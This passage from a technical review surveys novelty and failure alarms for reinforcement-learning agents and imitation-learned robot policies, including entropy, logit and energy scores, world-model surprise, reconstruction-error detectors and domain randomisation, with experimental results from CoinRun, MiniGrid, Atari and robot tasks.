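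The researchers trained a policy on only four levels for 2.5 million steps in each of 40 runs, and kept the 8 policies whose return converged to the maximum of 10. Each of these policies then played its own four levels to produce familiar frames, and newly generated levels to produce novel ones. The researchers saved a copy of each network just after its first update and another at the end of training, and scored the same test frames with both.

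The early copies, which had barely begun to learn the game, had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.78, with a median of 0.74. The finished copies were worse detectors, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.76 and a median of 0.63. Three detectors that learned from the images alone had medians of 0.65 to 0.69.

Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the early layers first learn general features of the game's images, and that later training concentrates on features that help the agent score. If so, ordinary reward-driven training can reduce sensitivity even without augmentation or an invariance loss. But the experiment doesn't establish this. Entropy on the training levels fell during training, as the method requires, so the finished policies must often have had equally low entropy on new levels. They may have lost the features that distinguish new levels, or kept those features and still chosen actions confidently.

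The new levels also came from the same generator as the training levels. An agent that had learned to play CoinRun in general should play them well and raise no alarm, so a lower AUROC could be a good result for that agent. These policies had probably not learned this. Later experiments with far more training found that CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels finished only about 63% of unseen levels, and training on four levels is even less likely to produce general skills. Many of the frames that the alarm missed may well have come from runs in which the policy was failing. Sedlmeier and colleagues' results do not show how entropy would behave in a policy that does generalise, which is the case that matters most here.

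### Confident probabilities, informative logits

There is direct evidence that a network can register a difference that its action probabilities don't show. In *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a trained "teacher" policy advises a "student" that is learning a related task. The teacher should advise only in states like those it trained on, so it needs a novelty detector.

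One test used a grid of four rooms. The teacher had learned to reach a goal that appeared at random places in the upper-left room. In the student's task, the goal could also appear in the lower-right room, where the teacher's experience didn't apply. Neither the entropy nor the largest action probability usefully separated the two cases. The energy score separated them better, and it slightly outperformed ODIN, a method that rescales the probabilities and needs novel examples for tuning. All these scores came from the same teacher, so the poor results for entropy did not show that the network had lost the information needed to tell the cases apart.

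Part of the reason may lie in how RL changes the logits. When the agent takes action a in a state, one basic update changes the energy score of that state by an amount proportional to

A · (π(a) − Σ π(j)²)

where A, the *advantage*, is how much better the action is than the policy's average, and the sum runs over all actions j. Suppose a policy gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%. The sum of squares is 0.82, so if the favoured action has a positive advantage, the bracket is 0.08 and the energy score rises. Late in training the policy nearly always takes its favoured action, and scores in the states it visits tend to go up. The argument gives no guarantee for states that the agent never visited, whose scores may be high too.

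Deng and colleagues therefore add a term to the teacher's training loss:

L = mean of max(0, m_in − φ)² over familiar states + mean of max(0, φ − m_out)² over novel states

It penalises familiar states that score below m_in and novel states that score above m_out. This made the separation much sharper and did not lower the teacher's final performance on its own task. In the classifier experiments, however, outlier exposure left performance on clean pictures intact but reduced it on altered ones, so the teacher could also have become worse at coping with altered versions of its task.

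In a second test, the student had to fetch a key and open a locked door. The teacher had never encountered a door. The door was visible both before and after the student got the key, but states scored as more familiar afterwards, when only ordinary navigation remained. The score therefore depended partly on whether the teacher's skill still applied, not just on whether an object was new.

Deng and colleagues assume that the difference between the tasks is visible in the observation. The first test also favoured detection because the teacher's goal moved around during training, so its policy had to encode where the goal was. A policy gives a detector less information about a change in something that never varied during training.

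### The moved coin

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often skipping the coin. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

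This failure, the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal, is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's probability averaged over many goals that an agent might pursue. The second, p_dev(τ), is the path's probability averaged over fixed rules for reacting to observations, with no goal assumed. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its return is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

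The researchers checked the definition on simulated paths through a grid. For paths that headed to the goal's old position, −log p_agt was 14.1 and −log p_dev was 30, so the first explanation fitted far better. For paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route, the values were 72 and 69, so the second fitted better.

Moving the coin is a good test for an alarm because the change is harmful but the agent still moves skilfully. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could recover by requesting help in time, which a later benchmark, YRC-Bench, also tests. They trained the agent using PPO with the coin in its usual place. The helper was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, and it chose the next action whenever an alarm went off. They ran each alarm on 1,000 levels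 and compared how often the agent got the coin when it had help on the same share of steps.

They began with five alarms based on the agent's output for each frame:

- the largest action probability;
- the largest logit;
- the probability of the action that the agent actually took;
- the logit of that action;
- the entropy.

All five outperformed the unaided agent, and they did about equally well. Logits had no advantage over probabilities, unlike in the gridworld.

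These alarms responded little to the change. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from training, so that, for example, 20% of training steps would trigger a request for help. With the coin moved, the agent requested help at very close to 20% of steps, and other settings gave the same pattern. An alarm that detected the moved coin should have gone off more often. The comparison is rough, because the coin is in view for only part of a run and the helper's actions change what happens next.

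The requests also came too late. Few came near the coin, and most came at the far right wall, where the coin had always been in training. By then the agent had run past the coin, so the alarm was responding to the result of the mistake. In a game the agent only loses points, but a robot may have done damage by then.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. The version using features from the agent's penultimate layer clearly beat the five output-based alarms, while the version using raw images barely beat them. A coin covers very few pixels compared with the ground and the background, which may explain the weak result with images.

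A much simpler method, requesting help at random with a fixed probability at every step, significantly beat the five output-based alarms and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some bring in the helper before the agent has passed the coin. Deep SVDD on the agent's features also triggered requests throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no link between these requests and the appearance of the coin. Its better return is therefore not evidence that it detected the change.

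### Alarms trained on the test environment

To see how much room there was for improvement, Trinh and colleagues used RL to train two alarms on levels with the coin already moved. Each alarm learned when to leave control with the agent and when to hand it to the helper. This training would be impossible in a real deployment, where the change is unknown in advance, but it gives an idea of how well an alarm could do with a particular input. Both alarms did far better than every earlier method, and better than the helper playing alone.

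| Input to the alarm | Help requested with the coin present | Help requested with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The alarm that received raw images learned to go off when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The alarm that received the agent's features tended to go off near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump. The coin was often on a ledge in the training data for these alarms, so going off near ledges brought in the helper at useful moments even if the alarm didn't detect the coin.

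Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not capture the coin's existence. They attribute this to PPO's failure to capture things that aren't immediately relevant to the reward. This is plausible because running right always led to the coin in training, so the agent could earn the full reward without encoding the coin.

Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, though. The reward for the second alarm depended on collecting coins, not on reporting where they were. Training could therefore settle on asking near ledges if that worked well enough, even if the features also contained information about the coin.

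The two request rates suggest that the features carry some information about the coin. The rates differ by 7.3 percentage points, so the total variation distance t between the features with the coin present and with it absent is at least 0.073, apart from sampling error. But the difference may come from the terrain around the coin, which would not help detect that the coin has moved. Researchers could test this by erasing the coin from otherwise identical frames and checking whether the features change.

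*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a related test of the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference, which supports the idea that the coin has little effect on the output. However, maps of which pixels influenced the critic did not rule out some role for the coin, and the agents missed moved coins less often than a policy that could not see the coin would. The agents apparently remained at least slightly sensitive to the coin.

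### A feature for coins

Four years earlier, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had reported a coin feature in a CoinRun agent. The researchers trained the agent with PPO for about two billion steps, until it failed about one level in 200. They then searched its network for combinations of internal numbers that respond to particular kinds of object. One combination, in the third of five convolutional layers, responded strongly to coins. At one point the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the critic's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%.

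This doesn't necessarily contradict Trinh and colleagues, because the two studies examined different networks and layers. A coin feature in the middle of a network may not be detectable in the penultimate layer if the policy doesn't use it. When researchers later moved the coin in a slightly different version of the game, Hilton and colleagues' published agent ran past it too, so an agent can evidently have a feature that responds to coins without having a policy that pursues them.

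The coin feature also needs careful interpretation, because coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could produce that rise by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. The sizes of these contributions therefore don't show how the critic would respond to a coin without a wall.

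Their strongest evidence that the features matter comes from removing the features for saws and left-moving enemies from the network, but they did not do this for coins. After they removed the saw feature, collisions with saws ended 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%. When they instead made the saws invisible in the images, the figure was 32.2%. The edited agent therefore still detected many saws by other means, so information about an object can survive outside the feature identified for it. Similarly, a detector's failure on one layer does not prove that the whole network is insensitive to the change.

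Hilton and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. They trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of eight features per agent made sense, for instance by responding consistently to the same kind of object. The table gives averages over both agents, and the feature results are also averaged over both judges.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
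|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The agents trained on few levels seemed to use irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level would take, while those trained on many levels had features for the objects that mattered in play. Hilton and colleagues propose the *diversity hypothesis* that interpretable features tend to arise when, and only when, the training situations vary enough at the relevant level of detail. They consider it highly unproven. The judging was subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

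If the hypothesis is right, varied training could make some novelties easier to detect, because the network would represent objects separately instead of memorising whole scenes. That would count against the suspected trade-off. But features that people can interpret are not necessarily good inputs for a detector. An agent that has memorised the backgrounds of 100 levels might respond very differently to any new background, which would make new levels easy to flag.

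Varied training also helps only with the features that vary. Agents trained on 100,000 levels still did not learn to pursue the coin if it was always at the end of the level during training. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably in the test. A moved coin is then in-distribution, so there is less reason for an alarm to go off.

None of these CoinRun studies compared alarms on agents trained with and without a generalisation method. Sedlmeier and colleagues varied how long the network trained. Trinh and colleagues varied the alarm but trained the agent in only one way. Hilton and colleagues changed how well their agents generalised by varying the number of training levels, but did not test a novelty detector. The moved-coin result shows that ordinary RL can leave an alarm with little to detect, but not whether augmentation or an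 invariance loss would leave it with even less.

### Robot policies learned from demonstrations

Much recent work on alarms that use a policy's output concerns robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations, without a reward. (The fifteen detectors for RL agents that Mittag and colleagues compared in November 2026 score states or transitions, not action probabilities.) The pillar problem is more acute with imitation. If some demonstrators passed the pillar on the left and others on the right, the policy should give both routes high probability, so a spread of actions is normal.

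Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes Sentinel, a monitor that avoids this problem by checking whether the policy's plans agree over time. The policies predict a sequence of future actions, carry out the first few and then predict again. Suppose a robot plans 16 moves, makes 8 of them and plans another 16. The last 8 moves of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. Sentinel draws many samples of each plan and measures the statistical distance D between the two distributions over the shared moments. It adds up the distances during the run:

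η = Σ D(old plan, new plan)

If both plans give left and right equal chances, D is near zero, even if individual samples differ widely. If left was clearly more likely under the old plan and right is clearly more likely under the new one, D is large. The alarm goes off when η exceeds a threshold set using successful runs.

In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The table compares Sentinel's consistency check with two other alarms on the unfamiliar boxes. One measures how far the output of the policy's image encoder lies from its output in earlier successful runs, and the other is based on the variance of the actions.

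| Alarm | Failures caught | Successes without a false alarm | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own encoder | 100% | 0% | 1.6 s |
| Variance of the actions | 28% | 100% | 17.3 s |
| Consistency check | 99% | 93% | 14.7 s |

The encoder alarm went off in every run with an unfamiliar box, including those in which the robots closed the box. On familiar boxes, it stayed silent in 98% of successful runs. The policy could therefore often handle a change that its encoder still registered, which is useful evidence against a strict trade-off between generalising and detecting novelty. However, Agia did not vary how the policy was trained, and an encoder trained by RL might behave differently.

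The encoder alarm was useless as a failure alarm on these boxes because it could not distinguish successes from failures. The consistency check could distinguish them, but it took about nine times as long.

The consistency check often misses failures in which the robot steadily does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where most failures were of this kind. An agent that runs confidently past the coin because of goal misgeneralisation would fail in the same way. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check, from camera footage and a description of the task, whether the robot is making progress. With both parts, it caught 93% of the failures in these tests, with a 7% increase in false alarms. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, the combined monitor caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm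 in ten successful runs.

The vision-language model works from the camera images and the intended goal, so it does not depend on what the policy has learned to represent. It was slow (the model Agia used most took an average of 14 seconds to respond), but such failures usually develop gradually.

A simpler monitor, *ActProbe* (2026), uses only the planned actions. It measures how much consecutive plans disagree and how large the planned movements are, so it needs no repeated sampling or access to the policy's internals. On unfamiliar tasks, its AUROC for early detection of failures was 9% higher than that of the methods it was compared with, and it could raise an alarm before a failure was visible.

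Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to separate harmful from harmless novelty. Their alarm for imitation policies goes off only if the encoder's output has been unfamiliar for some time and the planned actions have also been unusually uncertain, so an unfamiliar box that the policy handles confidently would not trigger it. In five simulated and real environments, the alarm predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the methods they compared it with.

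However, both signs depend on the same encoder. In the red tape case, neither score could change until the robot had driven onto the weak panel and its camera images showed the consequences.

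## Experiments on RL agents: alarms that use a self-supervised model

A policy may choose its actions as confidently in an unfamiliar situation as in a familiar one. An alarm can also use a world model's prediction error, which should rise when, for example, a robot on a wet floor fails to turn.

Many agents already contain such a model, because predicting the future is a common auxiliary objective. The same objective could therefore help an agent generalise and also supply its alarm, which would count against the suspected trade-off. Much depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts representations instead of pixels, as SPR does, the error is

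e = ‖f(φ(o), a) − φ(o′)‖

where o and o′ are successive observations, φ is the encoder, and f predicts the next representation from the present one and the action a. A change raises e only if it alters the representation in a way that f fails to predict. If augmentation has removed the colour of floor tape from φ, red tape cannot raise the error. The alarm can also fade if the model keeps learning after deployment, because it may learn to predict the change.

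### Surprise in DreamerV2

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) built an alarm from DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates.

At every step, DreamerV2 estimates a latent state z, its internal description of the situation, in two stages. It first predicts z from a history h, which summarises earlier images and actions. When the new image x arrives, it corrects the prediction. Both estimates are probability distributions, and the *surprise* is the KL divergence of the corrected one from the predicted one:

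surprise = KL(p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)), where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z) / Q(z))

Surprise is zero if the image doesn't change the model's prediction, and it grows with the size of the change. DreamerV2's training loss includes surprise, so training makes surprise small in familiar situations.

An alarm based on surprise would normally need a threshold, and choosing a good one takes some idea of how large the novelties will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid this by asking the same model for two more estimates of z, one from the image with a blank history, p(z | x), and one from neither source, p(z | ∅). The alarm goes off when this inequality fails:

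KL(p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)) ≤ KL(p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | ∅)) − KL(p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | x))

The left side measures how far the model's prediction from the history was from its corrected estimate. The right side measures how much closer the image alone brings the model to that estimate, compared with having no information. In a familiar situation, the model predicts well from the history and the image is informative, so the left side should be smaller.

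One of the test environments is MiniGrid, a small grid world in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Suppose z recorded only whether the door was open, and the agent had just used the key.

| | Door opens as usual | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is open, from history | 95% | 95% |
| From the image | 90% | 10% |
| From neither | 50% | 50% |
| From both | 99% | 1% |
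| Left side (surprise) | 0.02 | 2.91 |
| Right side | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Alarm | No | Yes |

A strange image can also set off the alarm by making the right side negative. For example, if the image alone gives a 10% chance that the door is open, but the image and history together give 60%, the right side is −0.73. The left side measures surprise, which is never negative, so it exceeds the right side and the alarm goes off.

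The inequality isn't guaranteed to hold in familiar situations, because its derivation assumes that training has made surprise very small and that the image provides useful information. A familiar but uninformative image, such as a blank wall, would bring the right side close to zero, and a little surprise could then cause a false alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality is an approximation and can fail for reasons other than novelty.

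### What the alarm caught

They trained agents in MiniGrid, Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite (a set of simulated bodies to control), froze the agents and changed the environments. The alarm's false-positive rate was at most 1% in the unchanged environments. RIQN, an earlier detector that uses an ensemble of prediction models, averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the control tasks.

Detection varied much more. The delay in the table is the average number of steps from when a change first became observable to the alarm.

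| Environment | Change | AUROC of surprise | Delay of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Lava around the goal | 0.73 | 0.1 |
| Atari Freeway | Cars turn black | at least 0.99 | at most 0.01 |
| Atari Freeway | Cars become invisible | at least 0.99 | at most 0.01 |
| Atari Seaquest | Gravity gradually strengthens | 0.95 | 46 |
| Atari Boxing | One arm stops working | 0.71 | 53 |
| Walker | Much higher friction | at least 0.99 | 6 |
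| Walker | Mild noise in the images | 0.57 | 18 |
| Quadruped | Slightly stiffer joints (damping) | 0.51 | 90 |
| Quadruped | Stiffer joints (damping) | 0.51 | 113 |

The AUROC measures only surprise, the left side of the inequality, whereas the delay reflects the whole alarm. This may be why the alarm detected the lava almost immediately even though surprise alone distinguished it from the normal environment only moderately well. For the quadruped's stiffer joints, surprise was no better than guessing, and the alarm took about a hundred steps to go off. The published results don't include returns for the changed environments, so it is unclear whether the stiffer joints made the agent perform worse.

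DreamerV2's alarm detected the black cars at once. The model also trains its latent state to reconstruct the image, which encourages it to encode colour. None of these agents trained with recoloured images, so the experiment doesn't show whether augmentation meant to make them invariant to colour would have prevented the alarm from detecting the change.

The alarm was weaker with IRIS, a world model built on a transformer. On the three Freeway changes, its AUROC was 0.77 for invisible cars, 0.88 for black cars and 0.68 for cars that froze in place, compared with at least 0.98 for DreamerV2. Zollicoffer and colleagues connect this to situations that were rare in IRIS's training. They also had to adapt the inequality to a different architecture, which may partly explain the lower scores. A diffusion-based model generates images directly and has no latent state to compare, so Zollicoffer and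 colleagues used differences between its predicted images and got AUROCs of about 0.98.

They also compared surprise with the entropy of DreamerV2's policy and found only a weak relationship at every stage of training. A policy can evidently stay confident when the world model's prediction fails, which supports using a separate alarm.

### A false alarm that wider training removed

A world model learns only from what its agent encounters, and an agent that gets better at its task explores less. In MiniGrid, the agent always started on the left of the door and walked to a goal on the right, so it had little reason to turn round and look at the door from behind.

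Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the task, and counted an alarm as correct only if it came when the agent interacted with the disabled goal. The agent now sometimes saw the back of the door, which set off the alarm instead, and the alarm's accuracy was 0.49. They then trained another agent that started sometimes on one side of the door and sometimes on the other, and accuracy rose to 0.91.

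Here, wider experience improved the alarm. Training from both sides of the door showed the model what the back looks like, so that view became in-distribution. An invariance loss would instead have trained the model to treat the back like the front.

The size of the improvement also depends on the definition of novelty. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that the back of the door was new to the first agent. An engineer who wanted a record of everything the agent had never encountered would have counted that alarm as correct.

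Designers can also use training to remove a chosen source of surprise. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to find faulty sensors in a simulated car. Their method switches off suspect sensors and keeps a combination that gives low surprise. Switching off a sensor would itself raise surprise, so they trained the model with sensors randomly blanked out. This was meant to make a blank sensor unsurprising while noise remained surprising. A designer would want that if the two kinds of novelty call for different responses.

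In their tests, surprise increased with the strength of the noise. They also trained an agent on images with added random noise, but reported its driving scores, not its surprise. Measuring whether that training lowered the agent's surprise at noise would directly test the trade-off.

Another of their comparisons shows the drawback of preparing for only one kind of novelty. They corrupted three quarters of the images and used either surprise or a classifier trained to recognise random noise to decide which images the car should ignore. With random noise, the car scored 572 on average using the classifier and 242 using surprise. With glare, it scored −578 using the classifier and 100 using surprise. The classifier also did better than surprise with partly covered images, but much worse with jitter and colour fringing.

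### A guaranteed detection rate

An alarm can also come from a model separate from the agent. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) train five conditional variational autoencoders to encode and reconstruct the agent's next state, given its current one. These networks learn a distribution over possible next states. A transition that was rare or absent in training should be hard to reconstruct, so the reconstruction error is the novelty score.

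To set the threshold, Prashant and colleagues record the errors of all five networks in the training environment and sort them from smallest to largest. For a chosen δ, the threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The alarm goes off if all five networks' errors on a new transition are at or above the threshold. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, or 95% for δ = 0.05.

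The guarantee needs an assumption about novel transitions, because the calibration uses only familiar ones. With δ = 0.05, about 95% of familiar errors lie above the threshold. If novel errors tend to be at least as large as familiar ones, at least that share of them will too. But a change that makes the next state easier to reconstruct could produce smaller errors.

Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak, because an alarm that went off at random on 95% of steps would also catch 95% of novel transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they reduce false alarms by requiring five networks to agree. But this requirement also weakens the detection guarantee. If each network exceeded the threshold on 95% of novel transitions, independently of the others, all five would do so on only 77%.

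The AUROC is therefore more informative than the guarantee. When Prashant and colleagues changed physical parameters such as gravity or randomly disturbed the agent's actions, their detector's AUROC averaged between 0.73 and 0.81 across four simulated control tasks. Two earlier detectors that model transitions, PEDM and DEXTER, averaged between 0.65 and 0.80. DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions in three of the four tasks.

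The networks take the environment's state as input, so an invariance loss in the agent cannot remove information from them. But the agent's behaviour still determines which transitions the networks learn from and later score.

### Learning after deployment

Some agents keep learning in use, which affects the alarm in a more direct way. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, introduced an early method of this kind. Its network has an encoder that feeds both the policy's output layers and a second set of layers for a self-supervised task. Before deployment, training minimises

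J + αL

where J is the reward-based loss, L is the self-supervised loss and α sets its weight. After deployment there is no reward, so the agent continues with L alone. At every step, it makes one small adjustment to the encoder and the self-supervised layers, and leaves the policy's output layers as they were.

L was an inverse-dynamics loss in the tasks that involved controlling bodies and robot arms, and the error in predicting an image's rotation in maze navigation. Hansen and colleagues avoided predicting future representations because the encoder could then learn to produce the same representation for every input. If that happened, an alarm based on the prediction loss would never go off.

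Adaptation improved generalisation in 31 of 36 test environments. A real robot arm pushing a cube across a patterned tablecloth succeeded in 88% of attempts with adaptation and 64% without it. In a simulated version with changes to the cube, the arm's mounting and its speed, adaptation raised the success rate from 48% to 76%.

L could also serve as an alarm, since it should be higher in unfamiliar surroundings, but the agent lowers L by adapting. Suppose L averages 0.2 in training and 1.0 in a new building, the alarm sounds when L is above 0.4, and each step removes 1% of L's remaining excess over 0.2. The alarm would stop after about 138 steps, although the building would differ from the training environment as much as before.

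A designer may be content if the agent now copes with the building, but a falling loss doesn't guarantee that it does. When Hansen and colleagues used inverse dynamics instead of rotation in the maze, adaptation cut the average return under changed lighting from 239 to −460. An alarm based on L could therefore stop while the agent was getting worse at its task.

Hansen and colleagues mainly report returns and success rates, which don't show how L would perform as an alarm. Domberg and Schildbach (2026) provide more recent measurements in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. Their agents use DreamerV3 to predict sensor readings and rewards over the next 15 steps. If either prediction error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the agent starts retraining its world model and policy. Unlike Hansen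 and colleagues' method, this requires a reward in deployment.

In one experiment, researchers halved the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint in a simulated walking figure. The return dropped and the error in predicting reward rose. Within 10,000 steps of retraining, most measurements were moving back towards their earlier values, although the joint was still damaged. When the researchers moved an agent from a simulator to a real model car, the error in predicting sensor readings jumped, then largely subsided over about 40,000 steps, but remained somewhat higher than in the simulator.

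This is direct evidence that adaptation lowers the signal from a prediction-error alarm while the change persists. In most of these cases, the agent had largely recovered, so the lower error reflected a real improvement. The retraining used only data from after the change, so a repaired joint might now be unfamiliar and set off the alarm again.

Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average error in its sensor predictions barely changed. The error rose sharply for one reading, the car's rate of turn, but averaging the readings hid this. An alarm that monitored each reading separately might have caught it. During retraining, the car learned to drive slowly enough not to slip. A lower prediction error can therefore come from cautious behaviour as well as from a better model.

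To preserve a record of the original change, an engineer could use a frozen copy of the world model for the alarm and let only the agent's copy learn. The frozen copy would keep measuring novelty against the original training set. It would also keep raising alarms about changes the agent had learned to handle, so the engineer might want signals from both copies.

### Recoloured objects in models that do not reconstruct images

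Many recent world models predict representations without reconstructing images, so they have less reason than DreamerV2 to encode colour. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe one that turns each image into 192 numbers and trains on two terms:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λR

Here ẑ is the predicted next representation, z is the actual one, and λ sets the weight of the second term, R. This term penalises the network when its representations do not follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which stops them all from becoming identical. The model learns from recorded actions without a reward and then plans its own actions to reach a goal image, so it closely resembles an RL agent.

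Maes and colleagues tested a self-supervised model's prediction error as an alarm in three simulated tasks by suddenly moving an object to a random place or changing its colour. Moving the object raised the error significantly in all three tasks, while changing its colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This looks like the suspected trade-off between generalising and detecting novelty, since training does little to make the model encode colour and the alarm reacts weakly to colour changes.

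Maes and colleagues present the difference as evidence that the model is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. Other researchers want an alarm that responds to both. In *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026), a paper on outdoor robots, the events that should raise the error include sudden colour swaps and jumps in brightness, as well as objects that jump to a new place and video played backwards.

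Later measurements also cast doubt on the weak response to colour. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) found that colour changes raised the error of LeWorldModel, and also of DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, two models that predict the representations of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. In a block-pushing task, a colour change raised DINO-WM's error about 16 times as much as a wrong action did, and JEPA-WM's about six times as much. A model can therefore react strongly to colour without having been trained to reconstruct images.

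However, the size of the reaction didn't reflect how new the colour was. In 233 of 256 runs, LeWorldModel's error was higher when the block turned the agent's familiar blue than when it turned an orange that was new to the task. In those runs, an alarm based on this error would rate the familiar colour as more novel.

The timing of the change also matters. Maes and colleagues changed the colour in the middle of a run, after the model had processed the old colour. If the whole run has an unusual colour, the model can carry that colour forward into its prediction, and there may be no error to detect. Hristov and colleagues tested this with V-JEPA2, a video model that also predicts representations, and found that shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered its prediction error. Similarly, if a robot starts work in a building with unusual lamps, prediction error might miss the lamps even if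 the representation encodes them.

The colour information was still present in a larger version of V-JEPA2. A simple classifier using its representations identified with 98% accuracy which of four colour and brightness treatments a video had received. A detector that compared the representations with those of training videos might therefore catch a change that prediction error misses. Similarly, in the ResNet experiments, some detectors failed on compressed features while nearest-neighbour distances still worked.

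Prediction error was also unreliable for physical events in this larger model. Hristov and colleagues showed it a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In both settings, its average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. Falling through the platform, which is impossible, therefore produced a smaller error than stopping on it, so a guarantee like that of Prashant and colleagues would fail here. With a threshold chosen on separate clips, the alarm flagged about 69% of the physically possible events.

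*Two Actions from One State* (2026) has the closest comparison of training methods. It trains a world model, Fork-JEPA, to compare the futures that follow two different actions in the same situation. For each task, it tests both Fork-JEPA and LeWorldModel on 100 events in which an object either jumps to a new place or changes colour. The table gives the error after a jump divided by the error after a colour change.

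| Task | LeWorldModel | Fork-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Pushing a block | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The change in training increased the alarm's response to impossible movement relative to its response to colour, most strongly in the two-room task. This ratio can rise because the model reacts more to impossible movement or because it reacts less to colour, and only a weaker reaction to colour would mean that the alarm had lost some of its ability to detect novelty.

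## Experiments on RL agents: training in randomised environments

When Zollicoffer and colleagues let their MiniGrid agent start on either side of the door, a false alarm disappeared because the back of the door had become familiar. Domain randomisation deliberately widens what is familiar to the agent by varying physics as well as views. At the start of each training run, the program draws new simulator settings from a chosen range. These might be the robot's mass, the floor's grip, sensor noise or wall colour.

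Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, write φ for these settings and note that the critic learns roughly an average over them:

Q(s, a) ≈ average over φ of Q(s, a; φ)

If the real world's settings lie inside the range, the policy should work there without further training.

Training in randomised environments differs from using an invariance loss because nothing penalises the network for encoding the environment's settings. A robot that can infer the floor's grip from how its wheels respond can brake earlier when the floor is wet, so the reward may encourage it to encode grip. Varied training may also give a detector better features, as Hilton and colleagues suggested for CoinRun levels. But wall colour doesn't help the robot earn reward, so randomising it is much like recolouring the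 images.

### How a wider range moves the boundary

Suppose a detector measures how far the warehouse robot travels when it brakes from 2 metres per second. The distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the initial speed, μ is the grip of the floor and g is gravity. If μ varied between 0.5 and 0.7 in training, the distances in training ran from 0.29 to 0.41 metres. A wet floor with μ = 0.4 gives 0.51 metres, so the detector raises an alarm. If engineers widen the training range of μ to between 0.3 and 0.9, the distances run from 0.23 to 0.68 metres. The wet floor is then in-distribution, and the detector no longer raises an alarm.

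But suppose that worn brakes, which never occurred in training, stretch the distance on a dry floor to 0.6 metres. The detector with the narrow range would have caught this, whereas with the wide range it looks like a slippery floor. Randomising one setting can therefore hide a change in another if both have similar effects on whatever the detector measures.

A badly chosen range can also harm the policy. Danesh and colleagues describe how a legged robot may hold itself too high and tip over if its simulated body was too heavy during training, or slip on a real floor if the simulated one had too much grip. Their method, UARL (uncertainty-aware RL), starts with a narrow range and widens it only until the target environment looks familiar.

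### Critics that disagree outside the range

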